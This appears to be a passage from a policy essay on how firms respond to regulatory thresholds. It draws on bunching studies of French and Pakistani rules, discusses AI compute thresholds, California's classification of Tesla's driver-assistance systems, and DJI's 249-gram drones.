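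Garicano and colleagues thought misreporting was unlikely to explain much, because France employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009 and workers are hard to hide. But these firms did not need to hide anyone, since they declared every worker to social security and wrote a lower number on another form. Garicano and colleagues also found more investment per worker just below 50, which they interpreted as firms buying machines instead of hiring, but an understated headcount would produce the same pattern. Their better argument is that their cost estimate held up when they used the statistics office's payroll counts, because it depends on the drop beyond 50 and not on the spike. Askenazy and colleagues find that the drop does not appear in the payroll data either.

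The payroll evidence seems more conclusive on the spike than on growth. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms that understated their size later grew as fast as firms that did not, but they compared only firms that actually had 50 to 55 employees, which excludes any firm that really stopped hiring at 49. Similar doubts apply to the estimate by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, which IDP's *Regulation and Innovation* summarises, that the French duties cut total innovation by 5.7%.

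### Real and reported responses

A firm that stays at 49 employees to avoid the duties that begin at 50 obeys the law but gives up jobs and output. A firm that has 53 employees and declares 49 gives up very little output, but its staff lose the works council that the law entitles them to. Both produce the same spike at 49 in the tax data. If firms are limiting their size, the legislator might make the duties increase more gradually or move the threshold. If firms are underreporting their size, the better remedy is to check declared sizes against payroll records, as Askenazy and colleagues recommend.

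Real changes to a product can also help the regulator. A drone maker that cuts its aircraft to 249 grams to avoid a 250-gram threshold has made a drone that would hit a person with less force. The Japanese carmakers also made real changes, but harmful ones, because the rule rewarded heavier cars. So the regulator needs to know whether firms really changed the product and whether the change lowered the risk.

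One way tax researchers separate real changes in behavior from changes in reporting is to compare a person's own declaration with a record from someone else. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, did this for wage earners in Pakistan, whose employers also report their wages, and concluded that about two-thirds of their response to tax thresholds was real.

The other way is to find a threshold where real behaviour has almost no reason to change. Pakistani companies pay either a profit tax or a turnover tax, whichever is larger. At rates of 35% and 0.5%, a company moves from one to the other when its profit is 1.43% of turnover. Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, shows a sharp spike in the number of companies at that point. Moving to the turnover tax barely changes what a company earns from producing more, but it removes the reward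 for overstating costs, because costs don't reduce a tax on turnover. The spike therefore consists mostly of companies that had been overstating their costs and now did so less. Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2015), in *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity*, estimate that taxing turnover reduced evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income.

### Why many people near a notch do not respond

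Income tax in Pakistan also had notches, because the rate for each bracket applied to a person's whole income. Suppose the rate is 5% up to 100,000 rupees and 10% on everything for anyone who earns more. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 95,000, and someone who earns 101,000 keeps 90,900. Nobody should choose to earn between 100,000 and about 105,500, since earning less would leave them with more money and more free time. (The figures are invented.)

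Researchers can measure how many people fail to respond to a notch by counting those who remain just above it, since that range would be empty if everyone noticed the notch and could adjust. Kleven and Waseem studied all personal tax returns from 2006 to 2008 and found clear bunching below the notches. But of those in the range where they would have been better off earning less, about 90% of wage earners and 50–80% of the self-employed stayed there. If only one wage earner in ten responds, the spike below the notch is a tenth of the size it would be if all of them did.

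Several patterns suggest that people stayed in this range because they did not understand the tax. People who had filed returns before or showed other signs of financial sophistication were less likely to be in it, and those who had made the mistake once tended to make it again. Adjusting for such people statistically remains difficult. Simulations in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* suggest that the usual methods can understate responses and overstate the certainty of the estimates.

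In AI regulation, a small spike just below a threshold soon after a law takes effect is therefore weak evidence that firms can't avoid the law. Some firms may not have noticed the threshold yet, and others may need a product cycle to respond. A company with a legal department will probably behave more like Pakistan's self-employed than its wage earners, and may respond more strongly than either group.

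One of the Pakistani tax notches resembles the lines that AI laws draw based on a product's main use. The tax office classified people as self-employed, and taxed them at much higher rates, if more than half of their income came from self-employment. Kleven and Waseem found more people than expected just under one half and fewer than expected just over it. Filers could get under the threshold by reclassifying income, without earning less.

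### Effects far from the threshold

The bunching method covers only a narrow band of firm sizes around the threshold. But a firm that holds back this year starts next year from a smaller base, so the effect can build up over time. For example, if 10% of small firms become large each year and 20% of large firms become small, a third of firms are large in the long run. If a threshold deters a fifth of the firms that would have grown, only 8% of small firms become large each year, and the share of large firms settles at about 29%. That is about 14% fewer large firms, and most of the missing firms would have been well above the threshold.

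Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, studied how firms responded to a threshold in a Finnish payroll tax. From 1973 to 2009, firms with more than €50,500 in annual depreciation paid a rate about 2.5 percentage points higher. Using data on all Finnish firms from 1996 to 2016, they estimate that the threshold reduced the number of firms above it by 18%. The shortfall extended to firms whose depreciation was more than eight times the threshold. They also used only data from before the threshold was abolished to predict how firms would be distributed without it, and the prediction closely matched the distribution after the abolition.

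The notch also lowered employment, capital and value added by about 10% in the firms it affected. The usual comparison of firms above and below the line found almost no effect, since some firms were below it only because of the tax. The affected firms appear to have actually shrunk, because employment and value added fell along with the capital that the threshold measured. The French result may differ because a French firm could get under the line by changing one number on a form.

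### Too few AI models to count

Nobody appears to have published a bunching study of AI models. The most obvious threshold to study is the EU's, set at 10^25 FLOPs of training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that about 30 publicly available models exceeded that threshold in April 2025, and that two exceeded 10^26 FLOPs. It forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOPs by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

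These numbers are small for the method, especially since most models above a line are not close to it. If a smooth curve predicted three models just below 10^25, chance alone would produce five or more almost one time in five. By contrast, Ito and Sallee found 285 more cars than expected at 1,520 kg. The expected curve is also harder to draw for AI because developers use more compute each year, so the number of models at any given level would change quickly even without a law.

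A larger sample would solve only part of the problem. Bunching estimates describe the average response of many fairly similar firms, and the French and Pakistani studies provide little evidence about the largest ones. The firms that train the most powerful AI models are few, very large and unlike one another, and each releases only a few such models a year. If one of them keeps a dangerous model under a threshold, that may matter more than what the average developer does. To detect this, investigators have to examine individual products and ask what the firm would have built without the rule, as they can with chips designed to fall just inside American export limits.

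## The case of automated vehicles: driver assistance or self-driving

Regulators of automated cars have already had to examine individual products this way. In San Francisco, a passenger can pay for a ride in a Waymo with nobody at the wheel, or in a Tesla whose software does much of the steering and braking while a driver supervises. California treats the Waymo as an autonomous vehicle and the Tesla as a chauffeured car, so the companies have very different duties. The distinction comes from terms engineers wrote to describe cars.

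### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into six levels in its document J3016. It uses the term *dynamic driving task* for everything a driver does from moment to moment, including steering, braking, watching the road and reacting to what appears on it. The level depends on how much of this task the system performs and on who steps in when the system can't continue.

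| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human and system share them | Human | Human |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Human | Human, with or without a warning |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System, under set conditions | System | Human, when the system prompts |
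| 4 | High driving automation | System, under set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System, everywhere | System | System |

If a lorry drops a ladder on the motorway, the human in a Level 2 car has to notice it and brake, even if the car gives no warning. In a Level 3 car, the system has to notice it, and the human only has to stay in the driver's seat, ready to take over if the system prompts them.

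According to J3016, as quoted in the essay *Unsafe At Any Level*, levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the maker's design intent, so a track test cannot establish a car's level. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman writes that a car could cross the United States without any human help and still be Level 2 if its maker intends a human to supervise. As with the blood-pressure wristbands, an inspector has to infer that intention from what the maker says and does.

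A higher automation level doesn't mean a car can do more. The Level 3 systems from BMW and Mercedes worked only on motorways and at fairly low speeds. BMW's newer Level 2 system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, provided they keep watching the road. It costs €1,450, compared with €6,000 for the Level 3 system. CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Driving News* reported in February 2026 that both companies were dropping Level 3. They may be choosing the more lightly regulated category to avoid stricter rules, but the price of the sensors explains the decision at least as well.

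### How the levels became law

SAE International says the document defining its levels "is not a specification and imposes no requirements", but California made the levels a legal test. In 2012 the legislature passed a statute on vehicles that can drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote rules under it that count a vehicle as autonomous if it meets the description of Level 3, 4 or 5. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies that carry paying passengers, then made a DMV permit a condition of its own permits for autonomous vehicles.

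CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking*, the draft order for a review of the rules that began in August 2025, sets out the consequence for Level 2 cars. A Level 2 car is not autonomous under the DMV's rules, so its maker neither needs nor can get the DMV's permit for autonomous vehicles. The car therefore stays outside the commission's programme too.

Borrowing the levels spared firms from learning new terms, since the industry already used them. *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021) objects that the industry promoted J3016 as a basis for safety regulation, although it is explicitly not a safety standard, and then used Level 2 to put test vehicles on the road without oversight. According to *Unsafe At Any Level*, Thomas Sheridan, who came up with the idea of levels of automation in 1978, has said that he never meant them as a prescription for design.

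### Was Full Self-Driving Level 2 or Level 4?

In October 2020 Tesla began letting selected customers use a beta version of its Full Self-Driving software on city streets. In letters to the DMV late that year, the company classified the software as Level 2 and wrote that the finished city-streets feature would also be Level 2. The DMV accepted this, so Tesla could run the beta without following the state's rules for testing autonomous vehicles.

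The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith disagreed in 2021 in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*. He distinguished a feature's functional level (what its developer assumes it can do now) from its aspirational level (what the developer hopes it will eventually do). He accepted that Full Self-Driving was functionally Level 2, because it clearly needed an attentive human. But he thought it was aspirationally a self-driving system, because Tesla had put that goal in the name and described its current stage as "beta".

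Smith's legal argument depends on what it means for a car to be capable of driving without a human. California's statute covers the testing of autonomous vehicles with a human driver on board, so the legislature must have thought that some cars would fit that description. A car can therefore have the capability before it can drive safely, much as some children can drive a car but not safely. The statute also lets a manufacturer use employees, contractors or other people it designates as test drivers, who must sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and be able to take over immediately. Tesla gave its selected customers much the same instructions.

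Koopman reached a similar conclusion from the text of J3016. He argued that if Tesla meant the feature to work eventually without a human, it was a Level 4 feature under test, however much help it needed in the meantime. He inferred that intention from the feature's name, some promotional videos and Tesla's statements about future robotaxis. He and the law professor William Widen then analysed what Tesla had told the DMV and concluded that the beta was Level 4. The level affects who should be behind the wheel. A company testing Level 4 should use skilled safety drivers, who are covered by a separate SAE document, J3018, while a company selling Level 2 has to make the car acceptably safe with ordinary owners whose attention wanders.

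In January 2022 the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering how it classified the company's features, citing software updates, videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and the opinions of other experts. It did not reclassify them, and in December 2025 it still described them as driver assistance.

It is hard to say who was right, because both sides were arguing about an intention. Tesla had a strong argument under J3016, since the maker assigns the level and Tesla had stated its position in writing. Its critics had to show from advertising and executives' remarks that the company meant something else. Their test is also hard to limit, because many carmakers hope to sell self-driving cars one day, but few people would call every car with lane-keeping a test vehicle. Smith had been less sure in 2016 about Autopilot, Tesla's earlier system, because Tesla did not call it self-driving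 and its customers were on the road mainly to get somewhere.

The California DMV has since proposed wording that would help a regulator in such a dispute. Its *Express Terms* would apply the rules on test vehicles to any vehicle "designed with the goal of" operating at Level 3 or above, as well as to one already capable of it. To classify a vehicle, the department could also use any relevant information, such as demonstrations, other agencies' reports and the media, instead of relying on the maker's own description.

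### The ruling on names

The DMV also brought a case over Tesla's advertising. Tesla's website had described a system that could make long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In November 2025 an administrative law judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department adopted the judge's findings that December but reduced the penalty. It held that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names for driver assistance, permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days.

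On 17 February 2026 the DMV decided that Tesla had done enough. Tesla sued the state anyway because it objected to being labelled a false advertiser. According to CleanTechnica, Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that buyers were confused, and that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that they do not make the car autonomous.

In the same month, Tesla told the CPUC that its ride services in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area ran on a Level 2 system with human drivers in the cars. Tesla also argued in the filing that it should be free to market the service with words such as "driverless" and "Robotaxi", according to EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms*.

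The DMV found Tesla's product names misleading because the cars could not drive themselves. Koopman, however, treated the same words as evidence that Tesla meant the cars to do so one day, which supports the argument that Full Self-Driving was a Level 4 system under test. If Tesla drops the words, buyers are less likely to misunderstand the product, but a regulator trying to prove design intent has less evidence.

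### Duties on each side of the line

Pat Tsen, a deputy executive director at the CPUC, said on a podcast in March 2026 that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service". She compared it to an Uber ride in which the driver happens to use Full Self-Driving. Her statement follows from the commission's 2025 order, which excludes cars without a DMV autonomous vehicle permit from the programme. Tesla carries passengers under a charter-party permit, the kind limousine companies hold.

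| Duty | Waymo and Zoox | Tesla's ride service in California |
|---|---|---|
| DMV permit for autonomous vehicles | Required | Not required |
| CPUC charter-party permit | Required | Required |
| CPUC permit for autonomous service | Required | Not required |
| Passenger safety plan | Required for driverless service | Not required |
| Regular data on trips and miles | Required | Not required |
| Reports of stoppages | Required | Not required |
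| Federal crash reports | Required | Required |

The CPUC collects quarterly reports from companies in the autonomous programme, and a 2024 decision added details of individual collisions and stoppages, in which a car gets stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote help. The public can therefore compare how often Waymo's and Zoox's cars get stuck, but the commission has no such figures for Tesla. Federal crash reports fill only part of this gap because they leave out trips without crashes, so no one can calculate a crash rate from them.

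A permit also gives officials something to restrict. Waymo needed approval from both the DMV and the CPUC to expand across the Bay Area, and the CPUC gave its approval a year after the DMV (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026). In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after recent incidents and called its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The DMV has no equivalent permit to restrict for Tesla's rides, though the CPUC could still act against the charter-party permit, and the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can order a recall of any car.

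Tesla holds one Californian permit for autonomous vehicles. The DMV told ABC7 News (*Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*) that the permit has allowed the company to test with a safety driver since 2014 but does not allow it to collect fares. If Tesla called its ride service a test of autonomous cars, it would have to carry passengers free until it obtained further permits. By calling the cars driver assistance, it can charge immediately. California's categories therefore give a company a financial reason to claim that its cars can do less, at least while a person sits at the wheel.

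Tesla has applied for the more heavily regulated category elsewhere. In August 2026, Nevada's transport regulator authorised it to run up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles in the county that contains Las Vegas during its first year, compared with 1,000 for Waymo (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*, 2026). Tesla's choice of category evidently depends on the state's rules and on whether it is ready to remove the driver.

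### What a supervising driver adds

Carmakers have a serious argument that the line at Level 2 marks a real difference in safety. In comments to the CPUC, Tesla (2025) argued that the driver of a Level 2 car remains fully responsible, can switch the system off at any time, and is the main safeguard. The car warns drivers who stop paying attention and, if they don't respond, disengages the system for the rest of the drive. Tesla also trains its ride-service drivers in the classroom and on the road, and audits them afterwards.

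In support, Tesla cited one crash per 6.36 million miles for drivers using Autopilot, compared with one per 702,000 miles for all American drivers. It also said its Californian service had completed more than 40,000 rides by October 2025, almost all with the software on for at least part of the trip. Tesla had reported three events to the federal regulator and judged that the software caused none of them. In one, a customer opened a door into the path of a cyclist, and in the other two, another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind.

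These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The ninefold difference in crash rates is between Tesla's cars and all cars in the country, including old ones, on every kind of road. If the average ride was 10 miles, which is a guess, the 40,000 rides covered 400,000 miles, and ordinary drivers would together have a better than even chance of covering that distance without a crash. Tesla also cites insurance research that found fewer crashes among cars with driver assistance, but the five technologies in that research were warnings and emergency braking, not systems that steer the car for long stretches while a human watches.

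Human supervision also gets worse as the software improves. Koopman describes a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row. By then hardly any driver will be ready to brake when it fails to stop at the next one, whereas a car that missed half of them would keep its driver alert. The effect is easy to express as a product:

crashes per mile = system failures per mile × share of failures that the driver misses

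If a crude system fails once every 100 miles and its alert driver misses one failure in 1,000, it crashes once every 100,000 miles. A system that fails only once every 10,000 miles crashes just as often if its bored driver misses one failure in ten. These invented figures show how a hundredfold improvement in the software can leave the roads no safer, and why the presence of a person in the driver's seat is, by itself, a poor guide to the risk.

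Many drivers now seem to do little except supervise. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) reports that an Uber driver in San Francisco estimated he relied on Tesla's system about 95% of the time. His driving score in Uber's app rose from 70% to 98%, which supports the makers' case, but a score for smooth braking does not measure whether he would catch a rare failure. In March 2026 NHTSA moved an investigation of Full Self-Driving to the last stage before a possible recall. According to EVXL, it covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the system did not detect that glare, fog or dust had impaired its cameras.

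A supervising driver is therefore a real safeguard whose value depends on training, monitoring and the kind of failure. California's distinction between driver assistance and self-driving does not depend on any of these. The car falls in the same category whether the supervising driver is a trained Tesla employee, an Uber driver or a private owner.

### Approval in Europe

In Europe, Level 2 cars need approval under a United Nations regulation on driver assistance, which Koopman notes is still quite different from the rules for Levels 3 to 5. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority approved a more restrictive version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving than the American one, and stated that a car with it "is not self-driving". The European Transport Safety Council objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting behind closed doors could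 now allow hands-off driving in cities across the EU based on one national approval.

In early October 2026 Tesla began calling the product Tesla Assisted Driving on its European websites (Claims Journal, *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators*, 2026), but it kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American one. In November the Dutch authority approved a lower cap on how far the software may exceed the speed limit, 10% instead of 50% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). Tesla also tightened its monitoring of drivers.

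The EU's member states may vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve Tesla's assisted driving technology for the whole bloc. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France had been among the strongest critics, but its transport minister announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). A rejection would cancel the national approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have given.

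European regulators have kept the product in the driver-assistance category throughout this process. They could still get a slower car and closer monitoring, because Tesla needed their approval to sell the product. California's case was about advertising and ended with changes to it.

### Proposed replacements and their critics

Koopman would extend the rules for autonomous vehicles to Level 2 features that people could easily confuse with Level 4, and to any car whose movement someone can control remotely. He gives the example of a robotaxi with no controls inside, whose maker claims Level 2 status because a remote supervisor is watching it along with nine other cars. His proposal fits Weisbach's test from tax law, because passengers will readily swap a ride in a Level 4 car for a ride in a robotaxi like this one.

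Tesla replies that Toyota, Ford, BMW and many others sell Level 2 systems that anyone may use without a permit, and that limits on commercial drivers would hold them to stricter rules than private owners. This is a good argument against a rule covering all of Level 2, which would include a very large number of ordinary cars. It is weaker against a rule covering only cars that handle junctions and traffic lights by themselves, an ability an inspector could confirm in one drive.

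The CPUC could also add duties without changing anyone's category. It has a general power to regulate charter-party carriers, so it could require trip data from those that use Level 2 software. In a 2025 order, it asked companies about driver training, passenger notice, consent and insurance. Tesla accepted advance notice to passengers, and it accepted driver training in principle, as long as each company decides the content of its training. It opposed extra insurance and any duty to ask for consent at the start of a ride. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, covers matters such as permits and airports and leaves these questions open.

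*Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* proposes one set of rules for production systems similar to cruise control and another for test platforms, which would need trained drivers under J3018. This puts the stricter duty on the more dangerous systems, since ordinary customers are poor test drivers. But Smith, who also wants Tesla under the testing rules, concedes that the line between testing and deployment is unclear and that software updates and beta releases are making it less clear. A company that updates its cars every few weeks could avoid the testing rules by describing every version as finished.

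Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sorts vehicles by who is responsible for the driving rather than by SAE level. The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Some authorised features still need a *user-in-charge*, a person in the vehicle who must take over on request but is not legally responsible for how the car drives itself. Others need no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator oversees the journey. In both cases, the company behind the authorised vehicle is responsible for how it drives itself. The Act makes drivers' own liability clear, which J3016 was never meant to do. It does less to close the Level 2 loophole, because a maker that prefers to leave responsibility with the driver can choose not to seek authorisation.

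The British Act also restricts marketing that could make people think an unauthorised vehicle drives itself, and California pursued the same aim through its advertising rules. Such rules are easy to enforce because the evidence is public. *Unsafe At Any Level* cites a survey of 1,212 owners that found many were willing to look away from the road or do other things while the car drove. The researchers thought misunderstanding of the system might be one reason. But if Koopman is right about complacency, even a driver who knows exactly what the system is will stop paying attention after enough trouble-free miles.

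*Unsafe At Any Level* argues that manufacturers should be responsible when drivers lose attention in ways that research has long predicted. Engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor a machine for long periods, so a court could find that the designer should have foreseen a crash and guarded against it. After a fatal crash in 2018, Tesla argued that the driver knew Autopilot was imperfect and had ignored several warnings.

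In 2025 a Florida jury rejected a similar defence and awarded $243 million over a crash in which a Tesla ran a stop sign and hit a parked car, killing one person and seriously injuring another. The driver had been looking for his phone and believed the car would stop for obvious dangers. Liability of this kind does not depend on a car's level, so a company gains nothing in court by calling its product Level 2. But the crash happened in 2019, and Tesla put the software on many more cars before the verdict.

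## The case of drones: weight limits and risk categories

A carmaker decides a car's SAE level by stating what it intends, but anyone can check a drone's weight with a scale. Many aviation authorities impose fewer duties on drones lighter than 250 grams, and DJI, a Chinese maker of camera drones, has sold a series of models that weigh 249 grams. Drones therefore show that even when a threshold is easy to measure, manufacturers can design products to fall just below it.

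### The calculation behind 250 grams

In October 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prepared to enforce registration for hobby drones and asked a task force which ones it could safely exempt. The members, who included DJI, Amazon, Walmart, an airline pilots' union and an association of police chiefs, met for three days. They considered speed, altitude, flight time and cameras as criteria, but chose weight because owners could easily understand and apply it. The Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Registration Task Force's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) gives the calculation behind its 250-gram threshold.

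1. *Lethal energy.* British defence research had estimated that an object with 80 joules of kinetic energy has a 30% chance of killing a person it hits on the head.
2. *Speed of fall.* A drone that fails in mid-air speeds up until air resistance equals its weight, which happens when mg = ½ρCSV². Here m is the drone's mass, g is gravity, ρ is the density of air, C is the drag coefficient (how strongly the shape resists the air), S is the area facing the ground and V is the speed. The task force assumed a drag coefficient of 0.3 and an area of 10 by 20 centimetres.
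3. *Mass.* Kinetic energy is ½mV². Substituting the speed from step 2 gives an energy of m²g/(ρCS), which reaches 80 joules at about 245 grams. The task force gave its answer as 250 grams falling at 25 metres per second.
4. *Risk per hour.* The task force assumed that a drone fails once every 100 flight hours over a city with 0.0039 people per square metre, a fifth of them outdoors and exposed. The risk of a death is then (0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3) / 100, or 4.7 × 10^-8 per flight hour. That is less than one death in 20 million hours.

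The task force compared this with an acceptable level of about 10^-9 for commercial air transport and an actual level of about 5 × 10^-5 for general aviation (private and other non-airline flying). By these figures, a 250-gram drone was roughly a thousand times safer per hour than general aviation. Some members asked why a drone should have to be safer than that.

The weight in step 3 depends heavily on the drone's assumed shape. A drag coefficient of 0.3 is about that of a modern car, and a tumbling drone with four arms and propellers probably has more drag. With a coefficient of 0.6, 80 joules would correspond to about 346 grams. The 80-joule starting point was also a choice. *Defining a Lowest Risk UAS Category* (2017) points out that the task force in effect treated a 30% chance of death for anyone hit on the head as socially acceptable, then converted that energy into a weight because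 weight is convenient.

Step 4 gives even less reason to choose 250 grams specifically, because the drone's mass affects the result only through the 30% chance of death. If every hit were fatal, the estimate would rise to 1.6 × 10^-7, still about 320 times below the figure for general aviation. Lawfare, a site on law and security, noted that the task force gave no risk figures for drones of other weights, so readers could not see how much a higher or lower limit would change safety.

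The task force also assumed the population density of a crowded city. This made drones look more dangerous than they were, because the rules already prohibited flying over unprotected people. The task force left out collisions with aircraft because it had no data on them, which made drones look safer. Members representing crewed aviation objected to this omission. Others answered that birds weighing four pounds on average very rarely cause fatal accidents, though billions of them share the same low airspace.

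The members reached 250 grams by compromise. Some thought the limit would force people to register toys, some wanted no exemption at all, and some pointed out that other countries were using or considering limits of one or two kilograms. They agreed on 250 grams "for registration purposes only" and asked the FAA not to use it for operating restrictions unless safety required it. Other countries nevertheless soon adopted it for many other duties, according to DJI, which explains its design choices in an article called *Why Did DJI Create a 249-Gram Drone?*

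### The European categories

In 2019 the European Union adopted a larger scheme that includes the 250-gram limit. The scheme first sorts flights into three categories by risk. Flights in the *open* category need no prior permission. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the drone must stay within sight and no higher than 120 metres, and must not drop anything or carry dangerous goods. Flights that break one of these conditions usually fall into the *specific* category, where the operator must either get an authorisation or declare that the flight follows a standard scenario. The *certified* category covers the riskiest operations and has much stricter rules.

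Within the open category, the manufacturer labels each drone with a class from C0 to C4. A C0 drone weighs less than 250 grams and a C1 drone less than 900 grams. C2 and C3 cover heavier drones, and C4 covers model aircraft. The class determines how close to bystanders the drone may fly. A pilot may fly a C0 drone over individual bystanders but not over groups, must avoid flying a C1 drone over bystanders as far as possible, and may not fly a C2 drone over them at all.

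Some duties apply below 250 grams. According to EASA's *I bought a DJI Mini (weight 249g) how can I operate it?*, owners of a 249-gram camera drone must register with their national authority and put their operator number on the aircraft, though they need no training certificate. The camera triggers registration, unless the drone legally counts as a toy. The United States also considers the purpose of the flight. According to The Drone Girl, a website for drone pilots, hobbyists don't have to register drones under 250 grams, but a drone used for business must be registered at any weight.

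European rules use several tests to assign duties, which makes the jump in duties at 250 grams smaller. An owner who buys a 249-gram camera drone instead of a 260-gram one avoids a training course and has more freedom to fly near people, but still has to register because the drone has a camera. Manufacturers would also find it hard to design around the camera test, since people buy these drones for the camera.

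The toy test is much weaker. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Review of UK UAS Regulation* (2023) criticised the test, which Britain inherited from EU law, because whether a drone counted as a toy could depend on whether the seller had advertised or packaged it to attract children. A seller can change packaging quickly, as with the intended use of the blood-pressure wristbands.

### Designing to the gram

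DJI launched the Mavic Mini in October 2019 at 249 grams. It made a 199-gram version for Japan, which then exempted drones under 200 grams from its main flight rules. The Japanese version was lighter because it had a smaller battery, of 1,100 milliampere-hours, and a DJI representative confirmed at the time that the company made it to meet the Japanese limit, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). DJI told customers that they could fly it immediately without registration. It sold very well in Japan (DroneXL, 2020).

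A buyer can also push a drone over the limit by changing its battery. DJI has sold a larger battery for some of its Minis that gives longer flights but takes the aircraft over 250 grams. Regulators have therefore had to specify what counts toward a drone's weight. The American task force counted the aircraft and everything on board, including the payload. Britain's aviation authority proposed counting even the add-on radio module that older drones will need to broadcast their identity, so complying with one rule could move a drone into a heavier class under another.

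DJI presents the Mini as a safety measure. Its former head of policy, Brendan Schulman, wrote that when regulators called drones under 250 grams the safest, "we took that as a challenge". He argued that every flight with a Mini instead of a heavier drone makes the skies safer. In 2017, however, DJI had argued for a higher limit, saying that drones up to 2.2 kilograms should count as lowest-risk. The Drone Girl doubts that safety was the only motive for the Mini. She asks why DJI made a 199-gram version for Japan if 249 grams was safe enough for everyone else.

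Her question about DJI's motives is a good one, but the motives don't change how hard a falling drone hits someone. Under the task force's formula, impact energy rises with the square of the mass for a drone of the same shape. The 249-gram Mini would hit the ground with about 83 joules and the 199-gram version with about 53, more than a third less. Unlike the Japanese carmakers who added weight to reach an easier fuel-economy target, DJI changed its product in the way the rule was meant to encourage.

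The Mini's overall effect on the safety of people on the ground depends on what it replaced, just as the effect of the securities that American companies issued depended on whether they replaced debt or shares. The limit reduced the danger if most buyers would otherwise have bought a 600-gram drone, but if many would otherwise have bought nothing, it added drones flown by untrained pilots. None of the regulators or trade sites that discuss the Mini gives figures on what buyers would have done without it. Many people fly under the limit, however. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* estimated that up to 500,000 flyers could need a theory test once Britain lowered its limit.

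### The Mini 5 Pro and the 3% tolerance

In 2025 DJI released the Mini 5 Pro with a larger camera sensor, a declared weight of 249.9 grams and a C0 label. Buyers who weighed theirs typically found 252 or 253 grams. DJI gave the weight on its website as about 249.9 grams "plus or minus 4 g" and described the drone in its press release as "near 250g". A reviewer whose account DroneXL published found leaflets for both C0 and C1 in the box. By his scale, DJI had cut the battery from 77 grams in the previous model to 70, but the drone was still too heavy. He expected EASA to revoke the C0 label.

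EASA did not revoke it. According to DroneXL, EASA's drone project manager, Natale Di Rubbo, said in response to an enquiry that the draft European standard for class labels allows a 3% tolerance. The manufacturer must declare a weight below 250 grams, and the heaviest approved configuration may exceed that weight by no more than 3%. A drone declared at 249.9 grams can therefore weigh up to about 257 grams in practice, and a 253-gram drone can legally carry a label for drones under 250 grams.

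A tolerance normally allows for random variation between units. If the Mini 5 Pro varied randomly around 249.9 grams, about half would weigh less. The reviewer said he had not seen a single photograph from an ordinary buyer showing one under 250 grams, while reviewers who received early units had weighed them at 249.9. Owners of overweight drones are more likely to post photographs, so this is not a representative sample. But if the typical unit does weigh about 253 grams, the tolerance has become extra allowance that any manufacturer can plan to use.

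The three extra grams add little danger, raising the energy of a fall by about 2.5% under the task force's formula. The greater effect is that the threshold becomes harder to check. A police officer who weighs a Mini 5 Pro will put it in the wrong class, because its class now depends on a certificate. The tolerance also covers only manufacturers who certify a class-marked drone. A hobbyist's home-built 252-gram drone is over the limit, even though it is lighter than many Minis with a C0 label.

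The European tolerance does not apply to the 250-gram limit for hobby registration in the United States. Read literally, that limit would require an American hobbyist with a 253-gram unit to register. This has mattered little in practice because DJI does not sell the Mini 5 Pro there. Registration is also a light duty, since one registration covers every drone a hobbyist owns. The same aircraft can thus fall on different sides of a 250-gram line depending on whether the authority allows a tolerance around the declared weight.

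### Lowering the limit to 100 grams

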